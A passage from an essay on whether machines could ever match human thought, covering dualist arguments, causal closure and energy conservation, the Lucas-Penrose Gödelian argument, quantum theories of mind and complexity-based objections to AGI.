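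A person who adds, on the other hand, is definitely adding. Ross thought that denying this is self-defeating. Anyone who says "we never really add, we only simulate it" must have addition itself in mind, not a similar operation, to say what we never do.

The philosopher Peter Dillard objected to Feser's longer defence of Ross, *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013). Dillard argued that Ross shows only that we can't *tell* from the physical facts which function somebody is computing. We can invent a process called "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for a huge number of cell divisions and then produces the wrong chromosomes. The lower-level facts may not determine which of the two a cell is undergoing, but nobody concludes that cell division is immaterial. Feser replies that the cases aren't parallel because thoughts have meaning, unlike mitosis. That distinction is fair,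 but it doesn't explain how an immaterial act of thought fixes what "plus" means for numbers too long for anyone to read. Dillard raises a version of this worry too.

Even if Ross is right, his argument makes little difference to what machines can do. He wrote that a machine "adds the way puppets walk", but he also granted that it reliably gets the results we get, perhaps more reliably than we do. His own premise more or less commits him to this. If every finite set of outputs fits both real adding and something else, then no finite set of sums, proofs or judgments can show that its author was really thinking. A judge writes only a finite number of judgments in her career, so if Ross's argument works, it counts against the claim that machines think but not against the claim that they could write judgments as good as hers.

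### Eccles and the synapse

John Eccles, who shared the 1963 Nobel Prize in medicine for research on how nerve cells signal to one another, believed that the mind changes what those cells do. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the philosopher Karl Popper, he started from the unity of experience. We see a single scene, although separate regions of the brain respond to colour, shape and movement, and Eccles knew of no place where the brain puts them back together. He proposed that the self-conscious mind unites them by reading activity across the cortex and acting back on it. Popper added that if conscious minds made no difference to what animals do, it would be hard to see why natural selection favoured them.

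Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck later proposed a mechanism, in work published in 1992. When an impulse arrives at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the synapse often fails to release any chemical transmitter. Beck and Eccles argued that a quantum event determines whether it does, and that an intention can raise the odds of release at many synapses at once without supplying any energy. To use invented numbers, a synapse might normally release transmitter for 25 impulses in every 100, and for 30 when the person wishes to raise an arm. Across thousands of synapses, that increase could be enough to make a neuron fire when it otherwise wouldn't.

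But quantum mechanics fixes the odds as well as the energy. If the physical state of the synapse gives a 25 in 100 chance of release and a wish raises it to 30, that change breaks a physical law, even if the wish added no energy. Physiologists also have a good ordinary account of release, in which calcium flows into the nerve ending and triggers it. No experiment has shown that intentions change the odds beyond what the state of the brain already explains. Still, Eccles deserves credit for naming a place where the mind is supposed to act, which most dualists don't do.

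### What the Vatican has said

The Catholic Church rejects physicalism, but its view is closer to Aquinas's than to Eccles's. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, describes soul and body as forming a single nature, rather than the soul as a part lodged inside the body. According to the note, the soul still transcends the material world, and intellect and will are powers of the soul.

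The Vatican accepts that AI can surpass people in many specialised fields and can produce text and images that nobody can distinguish from human work. It limits some of its claims to the present, saying that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" or form authentic relationships. It sets no time limit on others, saying that AI is confined to a "logical-mathematical framework" that inherently limits it, and that no device that works only with data can measure up to what people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. These limits sound permanent, though the Vatican doesn't name a result that such a device would fail to produce.

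Several of the firmest statements are that AI performs tasks but doesn't think, that it can simulate empathy but can't feel it, and that only a human being is truly a moral agent, who acts freely and answers for the consequences. None of these is about results, so all of them could be true of a machine that wrote excellent judgments. The last would be a reason to keep a person responsible for the machine's judgments.

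The Church makes a separate claim about dignity. It teaches that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on any skill or achievement, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and an old person in pain all have it equally. A machine that outperformed every living judge wouldn't reduce that worth, so a Catholic who accepts this teaching doesn't need to believe that machines will always fall short of people.

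Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical to the subject. The Vatican's announcement of the *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its theme as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. The theme and date suggest a concern with human dignity and work, but they do not imply a forecast about what machines will be unable to do.

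### From an immaterial mind to "never"

Even if the judge's mind is partly non-physical, a dualist must defend three more claims to conclude that no machine will ever do her job: that the non-physical part makes her better at the job, that no machine could have such a part, and that no machine could produce equally good judgments another way. A dualist who can't defend all three can still be right about the mind, but has no argument that machines will never do the judge's job.

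Many dualists reject the claim that the non-physical part improves performance. Epiphenomenalists reject it by definition, because they hold that the non-physical mind has no physical effects. The property dualism that Chalmers defended in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) also rejects it, in effect. Property dualism holds that there is only one kind of stuff but that some of it has non-physical properties, such as the felt quality of pain. On Chalmers's version, a physical duplicate of the judge that felt nothing is conceivable, and it would write the same judgments. Descartes and Eccles do think that the mind affects behaviour, but a soul that can influence a verdict could presumably make it worse as well as better.

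What Turing called the theological objection holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given souls to people but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think. Turing accepted none of this, but he replied in theological terms. He argued that the objection restricts God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, probably along with a better brain for the soul to use, and could also give a soul to a machine. The machine's builders would be no more guilty of usurping God's power than parents are, because they would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

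This shows that God *could* give a machine a soul, not that he would. A Thomist can dispute even that he could. Turing allowed that God can't make one equal to two, and if a soul is by definition the form of a living body, a machine with a soul may be the same sort of contradiction. Aristotelians distinguish sharply between true substances, such as a dog or a tree, and artefacts, which are only parts that somebody has put together. But the Thomist's objection then depends entirely on this theory of artefacts, and its implications for living tissue that people grow on purpose are much less clear. The Church regards a child conceived in a laboratory as fully a person, so the involvement of technicians can't in itself rule out a soul.

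Dualists who don't appeal to God have even less reason to exclude machines. If laws of nature tie experience to certain patterns of activity in the brain, a device with the same patterns should have experiences too. Chalmers thinks so, and *A Homily on a Simile*, an essay critical of AI enthusiasts, lists this argument among the enthusiasts' main ones.

That leaves the claim that nothing else could do the soul's work, and the history of Descartes's speech test casts doubt on it. Descartes thought that only a rational soul could produce apt answers to any remark, but machines now produce them. Either these machines have souls, which few dualists would accept, or apt answers don't require one. If they don't, at least one ability that people credited to the soul was always possible without it. A dualist can say that moral discernment is different, and perhaps it is. One wrong prediction doesn't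 prove that the rest are wrong. But Cottingham's chapter compares Descartes's soul to a "God of the Gaps", which people invoke wherever science has not yet found an explanation, and that kind of argument gets weaker each time science finds one.

Chalmers's point that people might emulate even non-physical processes applies here too. If the soul's contributions follow a pattern that a computer can work out, a program could in principle reproduce them. If they are random with fixed odds, a source of random numbers could replace them. To rule out every such substitute, the dualist needs contributions that are neither computable nor merely random, and that also improve the judge's work. Penrose says much the same of a wholly physical brain, so whether the uncomputable ingredient is physical hardly matters to this part of the argument.

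### The evidence for causal closure

Interactionists have to deny causal closure, since it leaves nothing in the brain for a soul to cause. Nobody has proved causal closure. The case for it is that scientists have closely studied many physical events, including events in living bodies, and have never needed a mental force to explain them.

Some of the evidence comes from measurements of the body's energy balance. Around 1900 the American chemist Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days at a time and compared the energy they took from food with the heat and work they gave out. On average the two agreed to within about one per cent. This rules out a soul that supplies much of the body's power, but not one with a subtler effect. A resting body gives off about 100 watts, and one per cent of that is one watt, about the energy released each second by 10<sup>19</sup>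 of the molecular reactions that power our cells.

Evidence from nerve cells is more specific. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed how charged atoms crossing a cell's membrane produce the nerve impulse, and physiologists have since recorded single channels in the membrane opening and closing. They explain their findings with ordinary chemistry and electricity. But most of these recordings come from isolated cells, slices of tissue and animals, and no one has tracked every influence on a neuron in a person making a decision. The effects of drugs and brain injuries on thought show that the mind depends on the brain, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because an interactionist would also expect a soul that has to work through damaged tissue to get worse results.

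Many philosophers think there is a quicker way to refute interactionism. They argue that energy is always conserved, so nothing outside the physical world can move a neuron. The dispute goes back to Descartes, who compared the soul to a fountain keeper who diverts the flow in the nerves without changing the total amount of motion. Leibniz objected that direction matters too. When a ball bounces off a wall at the same speed, its momentum still changes, and because momentum is also conserved, the wall's momentum must change by an equal and opposite amount.

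Dualists have often tried to show that a soul could act without violating energy conservation. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, examine several attempts and conclude that they all fail. They recommend a bolder answer, which starts from a theorem connecting conservation laws to symmetries that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. It implies that energy is conserved if and only if the laws of physics stay the same over time. Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, adds that conservation is local, meaning that the energy in each region of space changes only by what flows through the region's boundary.

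Suppose that a soul pushes on a neuron in the judge's brain at three o'clock. The neuron then behaves differently from how it would have behaved in the same physical state at two, so the symmetry fails in that spot at that moment, and the theorem gives no reason to expect energy to be conserved there. Energy is still conserved everywhere else. Anyone who starts from the premise that energy is always conserved has therefore assumed that no soul ever acts, which is the point in dispute. Pitts, in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), accepts that interactionism implies non-conservation, at least if we leave quantum mechanics aside, and asks whether this is an objection or a consequence that its supporters can accept. Pitts says the same of property dualists who hold that mental properties influence behaviour.

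Horowitz argues in *The Law of Conservation of Mass and Energy Is Unwarranted* that the evidence for conservation comes from physical things acting on each other, so it can't show what would happen if something non-physical acted. Collins, in *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism*, also argues that the objection fails, given the role energy conservation plays in current physics.

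These replies are right that the quick refutation begs the question, but they give no reason to believe that souls act on neurons. Physicists have found that energy and momentum are conserved wherever they have checked carefully, so interactionists have to say that the exceptions occur in the brain, where checking is hardest. General relativity adds a further difficulty, because Einstein's equations are consistent only if the energy and momentum of matter balance at every point. Interactionists would have to revise those equations or find a place in them for the mind's influence. Causal closure is best seen as a well-supported generalisation that has not had its most demanding test, which would be in the brain.

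Such a test is at least conceivable. Eccles's hypothesis predicts that when a person is trying to move, some synapses will release transmitter more often than their physical state allows. A researcher would have to measure that state well enough to calculate the expected probability of release, find a steady departure from it, and show that the departure correlates with what the person is trying to do. Unknown physics would be the obvious rival explanation, so the researcher would also have to check for the same departure in tissue with no mind attached. A very accurate brain simulation could also provide evidence for interaction if it matched the real brain except when the person was making a decision. So could a finding that the brain has too few nerve cells for what the mind observably does, a possibility that the logician Kurt Gödel took seriously.

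None of these tests has produced a positive result, and present instruments can't carry out the more demanding ones. A positive result would be a major scientific discovery and would refute the physical premise. Even then, engineers might be able to use what it revealed, perhaps by growing synapses that respond to intentions and wiring them into a machine.

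## The case that the mind is physical but not computable

A person can accept that the brain is wholly physical and still deny that any digital computer could do what it does. This view rejects the computability premise, and the best-known argument for it comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no formal system of a certain kind can prove every truth of arithmetic. About thirty years later J. R. Lucas argued that, for any given computer, people can recognise truths that it must miss. Roger Penrose came to agree, and looked for the physics in the brain that would make this possible.

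### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer could check every step of a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms about zero, counting, addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its denial. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as the logician J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened it, is that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic is complete.

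Gödel started by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1, and we can combine these into a single number by using them as exponents of the first three primes: 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. This makes "y is the number of a proof of the formula numbered x" a relation between two numbers, like "y is a multiple of x" but far more complicated. Because checking a proof is mechanical, we can write this relation in the language of arithmetic.

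The key step is to make a formula refer to itself. Some formulas have a blank where a number can go. One of them is "There is no proof of the formula you get by taking formula number __ and filling its blank with its own number." This formula has a number too, which we can call *n*. Filling its blank with *n* gives a new formula, G. G is about the formula you get by filling the blank in formula *n* with *n*, which is G itself. So G is true exactly if the system has no proof of G.

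If the system proved G, that proof would have a number. Confirming that the number encodes a proof of G is routine arithmetic, so the system would also prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and since G is the claim that it has none, G is true. Adding G as an axiom lets the system prove G, but the enlarged system, if consistent, has a new Gödel sentence that it can't prove.

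A second theorem is that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that Peano arithmetic can prove that G is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent. Since a consistent system can't prove G, it can't prove that statement either.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

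1. A machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation, so someone could write out everything it can do as a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So that machine can't do everything that a mind can do.
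5. The same reasoning works against any other machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer could give the machine the missing sentence, or even a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences without end. Lucas replied that either change produces a different machine, which has its own sentence it can't prove. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who holds that the mind is a machine, has to move first by naming a particular machine. He expected machines to outdo people in many ways, and he didn't claim that people are better overall. He thought that people could build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, but not a single machine to simulate every piece, just as there is always a number bigger than a given one but no number bigger than all of them.

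Turing had already discussed an argument like this in 1950, which he called the mathematical objection. He pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that a person who catches a machine in a mistake has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine only, and that another machine might get the answer right.

Lucas thought the point about other machines was irrelevant, since he wanted to show that a mind differs from each machine, not that it beats them all at once. That is a fair reply about what minds are, but a much weaker one about whether machines can do people's work. A mathematician's job does not normally include confirming that the Gödel sentence of one particular computer is true, and if it did, a second computer with stronger axioms could do that task.

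The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated a human limit with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert. The sentence isn't a statement of arithmetic, so the parallel isn't exact, but it suggests that people, like machines, can have blind spots about themselves.

### How would anyone know that the machine is consistent?

The weakest part of Lucas's argument is the claim that a person can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. Lucas (2003) recalls in *The Gödelian Argument* that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection when he first heard the argument. If Lucas is a consistent formal system,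 he can't prove his own consistency using that system's methods.

Lucas answered that people aren't inconsistent systems. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system would assert anything. People assert some things and not others, and they give up a contradiction when they notice one. Lucas called their inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". In his later paper, he described two tests for a machine that a mechanist presents as a model of the mind. Lucas first asks whether the machine is consistent. If the mechanist won't vouch for that, the machine fails the first test, because it isn't a plausible model. If the mechanist does vouch for it, Lucas knows that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, and the machine fails the second test because it can't prove that sentence.

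But a mechanist can reasonably believe that a machine is consistent without being able to prove it, just as most people believe their own minds are. And if Lucas may take the mechanist's word that the machine is consistent, the machine could presumably do the same. Chalmers (1995) makes a similar point in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, arguing that a system can learn from an outside source that it is consistent without any contradiction. Gödel's theorem only rules out the system learning this entirely from its own resources.

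It can also be extremely hard to tell whether a system is consistent. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) gives the example of adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. Logicians can restate the hypothesis as a claim that every whole number passes a certain calculable test. If it were false, some number would fail the test, the failure could be proved in Peano arithmetic, and the enlarged system would be inconsistent. So the system is consistent if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, more than 150 years after Riemann posed the problem, nobody knew whether it was.

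Raatikainen argues in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that anyone who could tell whether any given formal system is consistent could also answer every question of the form "do all numbers pass this test?", and he sees no reason to think that people have such a power. Our confidence in consistency varies widely between systems. Hardly anyone doubts that the weakest systems of arithmetic are consistent, but some people have doubts about standard set theory, and for its strongest extensions the main evidence may be that no one has found a contradiction yet.

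Raatikainen argues that Gödel's theorems refute only mechanists who name a specific formal system and claim to know with mathematical certainty both that it is equivalent to the human mind and that it is consistent. Evidence about brains comes from experiments, which don't provide mathematical certainty, so it's hard to see why any mechanist would make all of these claims.

### Mathematicians who make mistakes

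Lucas's argument treats a mathematician as something that produces only truths, but real mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors on reflection. Putnam (1995), reviewing Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, agrees, but adds that a program that simulated them would also have to be able to retract its earlier conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs.

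A program could provisionally accept every statement of the form "all numbers pass this test", then try 0, 1, 2 and so on, withdrawing a statement if it finds a number that fails. It would eventually settle on the right answer for each statement, including every Gödel sentence, since those have this form. It could never confirm that a true statement is true, because there would always be more numbers to check. This would be a very impractical way to do mathematics, but it shows that Gödel's theorem limits programs that must never retract anything, and human beings don't meet that standard either.

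John Searle made a different objection to Penrose in *The Mystery of Consciousness*. A program that simulated a mathematician's brain could represent neurotransmitters, synapses and groups of cells without containing axioms of arithmetic or anything else about mathematics. It would calculate what the neurons do next, and as a result the simulated hand would write a proof.

Penrose could answer that we could treat all the theorems the simulated mathematician ever wrote as the output of a formal system, which would have a Gödel sentence. That seems right. But the system's rules would describe an entire brain, and nobody could tell by reading them whether the system was consistent. So Searle's objection does not remove the Gödel sentence, but it shows that there is little reason to think the mathematician would recognise it.

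The philosopher David Boyer noted that a person's lifetime output is finite, so some program could print it. Lucas replied that the issue is what a living person could still do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes this exchange among several about idealisation. Nobody could write Boyer's program until the mathematician had died, but his point shows that the argument is about an ideal mathematician with unlimited time rather than a real one.

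### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that at least one of two things must be true. Either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle.

Suppose a machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that an ideal human mathematician could prove. She proves only truths, so the machine produces only truths, and by Gödel's theorem it misses at least one. She can't prove that truth either, and she can't disprove it, because it is true. So if a machine can match her, there is a truth that she can never prove or disprove.

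Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is beyond it, but he didn't think he had proved this. He thought both halves of the disjunction counted against materialism. He reasoned that if the mind surpasses every finite machine, it must be more than the brain, which looks like a finite machine. If some problems are unsolvable for us, he argued, mathematics can't be our own creation, since a creator knows everything about what it has created. This last step is weak, because people invented the rules of chess and then spent centuries without knowing whether White can force a win.

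Koellner makes the argument precise in a formal theory called EAT, which combines Peano arithmetic with standard principles about truth and principles about what an ideal mathematician can prove. This mathematician knows every truth of pure logic, draws every consequence of what she knows, and never proves anything false. Whenever she can prove something, she can also prove that she can prove it. These assumptions are generous, since most truths of logic are too long to write down even using every particle in the observable universe. Koellner grants them so that, if Lucas's conclusion still doesn't follow, the failure can't be blamed on weak assumptions.

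The logician William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. But the half that Lucas wanted cannot be proved in EAT. Reinhardt showed that we can add to EAT, without contradiction, the claim that some Turing machine produces exactly what the ideal mathematician can prove. Timothy Carlson later showed that we can even add that she *knows* that some Turing machine does this. But we get a contradiction if we add that there is a particular Turing machine that she knows to be her equal.

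The difference is like that between knowing that some lottery ticket will win and knowing which one will. EAT allows the ideal mathematician to know that she is equivalent to a machine, but rules out her knowing which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose found a good argument against her knowing which machine she is, and mistook it for an argument against her being one. His results don't show that the human mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, but they do mean that anyone who wants to revive Lucas's argument has to supply and defend a new assumption.

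### Penrose's arguments of 1994

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose first argued that mathematicians don't rely on any program they could know to be sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion. Critics mostly accept this, because mathematicians could still rely on a program whose soundness they can't recognise. Penrose found that implausible because he thought the program would consist of axioms and rules, each obviously correct to the people who use it.

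Putnam replied that a program for a mathematician's brain might be as long as the New York telephone book. Each rule the mathematician consciously uses could be obvious, while the program that generates them is too complicated for anyone to see that it is sound. Chalmers added that many programs, such as neural networks, don't divide into axioms and rules.

Penrose's newer argument, which he placed near the end of the same discussion, doesn't require anybody to inspect the program. In Chalmers's simplified version it runs like this:

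1. Suppose that I know that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F together with the true statement "I am F". Adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound, so I know that F′ is sound too.
4. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
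6. But F′ is just my reasoning plus my knowledge that I am F, so it should be able to prove whatever I can. This is a contradiction.
7. So F doesn't capture my reasoning, and neither does any other formal system.

This shows only that I can't *know* that I am F. That would still be striking, since it seems to mean that neuroscientists could never discover which program a person's mathematical reasoning follows. Chalmers thinks the argument avoids the obvious mistakes of the earlier ones but fails because it assumes that I know I am sound. He shows that this assumption is contradictory on its own.

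Gödel's technique gives us a sentence H that is true exactly if a certain reasoner doesn't believe H. She can then argue: "If I believed H, I would believe something false. I am sound, so I don't believe H. Therefore H is true." She now believes H, which makes H false, so she isn't sound. She doesn't have to be a computer for this to happen. A soul, or a brain that ran on exotic physics, would have the same problem if it were certain of its own soundness. Krajewski (2020) likewise accepts that Gödel's theorems imply that we cannot prove our own consistency.

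Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, also points out that Penrose seems to need a notion of truth that applies without restriction, even to statements about truth. Such notions lead to paradoxes like "this sentence is false", which would make Penrose's premises inconsistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore tests the argument in DTK, a theory that allows statements about truth and provability to apply to one another while avoiding the paradoxes. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is still provable, but Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. Adding stronger principles about what the ideal mathematician can prove doesn't change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either.

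One of these critics, Feferman, found several technical errors in Penrose's account of Gödel's theorems, though he didn't think they undermined the wider case. Feferman himself thought it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but he said Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view.

### Quantum physics in the brain

Penrose is a materialist, so if the mind does something uncomputable, he needs a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, since a computer with a source of random numbers can simulate it to any desired accuracy.

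Penrose therefore proposes a change to the theory. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that combines two different arrangements of matter. Physicists disagree about what happens when we look and find only one of them. According to Penrose, the superposition collapses by itself, without any observer, after a time of about

t = ħ / E

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. He suggests that the outcome is neither random nor computable. The rule that it follows would belong to a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has yet written down.

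Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested where in the brain this might happen. Cells contain microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 millionths of a millimetre wide that act as scaffolding and transport tracks. In the theory he and Penrose developed in the 1990s, proteins in the microtubules of many neurons enter a shared superposition. Its collapse produces a moment of conscious experience and influences which neurons fire. If a collapse takes a fortieth of a second, the formula gives an *E* of about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules, roughly a trillionth of the typical heat energy of a single molecule at body temperature. The superposition would have to survive undisturbed inside living cells for that fortieth of a second.

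The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a quantum superposition in a microtubule couldn't last long enough to play a part in thought. Water molecules and charged atoms constantly jostle the microtubule, and each disturbance carries away information about which arrangement its proteins are in. This process, called decoherence, leaves the system behaving as if it were in one arrangement or the other. Tegmark estimated that it takes about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds for a superposition in a microtubule and about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing. The brain processes that matter to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long as the superposition in the microtubule would last.

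Hameroff published a reply in 2002 with the physicists Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński. They said that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition, with charges much too far apart, and that his own method gave a lifetime of 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds for the right one. They also argued that layers of charged atoms and ordered water might shield the microtubules and make the superposition last up to a thousand times longer, which would be long enough. The correction to the model is reasonable, but their argument also depends heavily on the shielding, which is much more speculative.

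Stanley Klein raised another problem in 1995, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Penrose accepts that neurons fire in the ordinary, non-quantum way, but he never explains what microtubules could do to a synapse by quantum means that they couldn't do by chemistry.

More recent experiments have somewhat encouraged the theory's supporters. In 2024 a team including Nathan Babcock and Philip Kurian reported signs of superradiance in microtubules at room temperature. In this quantum effect, many molecules emit light together, faster than they would separately. So warm, wet proteins can show collective quantum behaviour, but they emit the light in a tiny fraction of a second, and the experiment did not study gravity or thinking.

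In the same year, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness, so microtubules may be involved in how anaesthetics work. That fits Hameroff's theory, but it also fits many ordinary chemical explanations, because microtubules are the scaffolding and transport system of every neuron and stabilising them could affect many other processes.

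Physicists have tested the idea of gravitational collapse separately. In an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, published in 2020, they looked for the faint radiation that the simplest detailed model of such a collapse predicts. They saw too little for that model to be right. Penrose had never committed to the mechanism that produces the radiation, so his proposal survives, but it becomes harder to test.

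Even a superposition that lasted a second in a human neuron would not refute the computability premise. Quantum computers depend on superpositions, and they compute the same functions as Turing machines. For Penrose to be right, the *outcomes* of collapse must follow an uncomputable rule. No experiment could establish this just by recording outcomes, because for any finite record, there is a program that reproduces it. Physicists would need a well-tested theory that implied such a rule. At present the main reason to believe in one is the argument from Gödel's theorem, so if that argument fails, little reason remains.

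### Hypercomputation

Others besides Penrose have asked whether nature can compute things that Turing machines can't. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot introduced the word "hypercomputation" for this in 1999. They say that nobody knows whether physics allows it, and they don't claim that the brain does it.

Some proposals rely on completing infinitely many steps. A machine that took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third and so on would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by running each program and seeing whether it stopped. General relativity may permit regions of spacetime so distorted that an observer could receive the result of an endless calculation, but it seems safe to say that the brain contains none.

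Analogue proposals sound more relevant, because neurons work with continuous quantities. If all computer programs were numbered, a string of binary digits could record which ones eventually stop, with a 1 in the *n*th place if program *n* stops and a 0 if it doesn't. If a rod's length in metres were exactly this string read as a binary fraction, anyone who could measure the rod with unlimited precision could read off whether any given program stops.

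But the device goes beyond Turing machines only if the rod's length is accurate to infinitely many binary digits. By the 34th digit, the differences in length are smaller than an atom, and by about the 116th, they are smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect present theories of space to fail. A rod accurate to 116 digits would encode the answers to only 116 questions, which an ordinary computer could store in a short table. Someone would also have to cut the rod to the right length without knowing the answers beforehand.

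Brains are far less precise than this. The philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith cites an estimate that a neuron conveys roughly three to seven bits of information with each spike. A spike therefore distinguishes at most about 128 possibilities, and random noise obscures any finer differences.

Turing gave a similar answer to the objection that digital computers can't mimic the nervous system because it is continuous. He considered a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose answers are slightly inexact. It might give π as 3.14 one time and 3.13 the next. A digital computer couldn't predict the exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

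### Machines that use the same physics

Even if Penrose is right that mathematicians see truths by means of uncomputable events in their microtubules, it would take a further argument to show that a judge relies on such events when she weighs evidence. Penrose thinks that all conscious understanding depends on them, but the argument from Gödel's theorem is about arithmetic, and nobody has produced anything like a Gödel sentence for legal judgment.

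It also wouldn't follow that no *machine* could match the mathematician. The same-laws premise would still hold, and almost every plant and animal cell has microtubules. Biochemists routinely extract the protein that forms them from the brains of pigs and cattle, and under the right conditions it assembles into microtubules in a test tube. If collapse obeys the same law there as it does in a living brain, engineers could try to build a device that exploits it. They might fail, because they would have to learn how a brain uses collapse, and as Putnam notes, Penrose admits that he can't explain how a physical brain could do that. But this difficulty concerns the attainability premise.

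Lucas likewise thought that people might one day build a system of valves and relays so complicated that its parts no longer explained what it did, and that it might then answer even its own Gödel question. He would have called this creating a mind, and denied that the result was still a machine "within the meaning of the act". In the later paper, he again accepted that something made of silicon might one day have a mind of its own. Lucas can use "machine" in this narrow sense, but anyone who quotes him to show that nothing people build will ever match a human being is using the broad sense, which would include his silicon mind.

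## The case that the right program can never be found

Even if some computer program could do a judge's work, people might never find it. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> programs only 1,000 bits long, far too many to try one by one, and a program that could write judgments would be much longer. So a person can accept that the mind is physical, and that a computer could in principle do whatever the mind does, and still deny that people will ever build a machine to match it. One argument that they never will is that nobody can obtain a good enough mathematical model of a brain. Another is that no method could learn human behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time.

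### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book first published in 2022, argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone that of a person. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

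1. Building an AGI requires technology with intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Writing that software requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system, and nobody can build predictive models of this sort for complex systems.
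5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and evolves, so that even the range of states it can be in changes. A pocket calculator is complicated but not complex in this sense, since its makers can write down exactly how it behaves. Landgrebe and Smith count every organism as a complex system, and all of inanimate nature too. They accept that all these things obey the laws of physics, but they claim that people can't use those laws to work out what a complex system will do.

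### Ergodicity

The mathematical core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling dice is like this: one die rolled 6,000 times and 6,000 dice rolled once each will both average about 3.5. In symbols, a process is ergodic with respect to a quantity X if

lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

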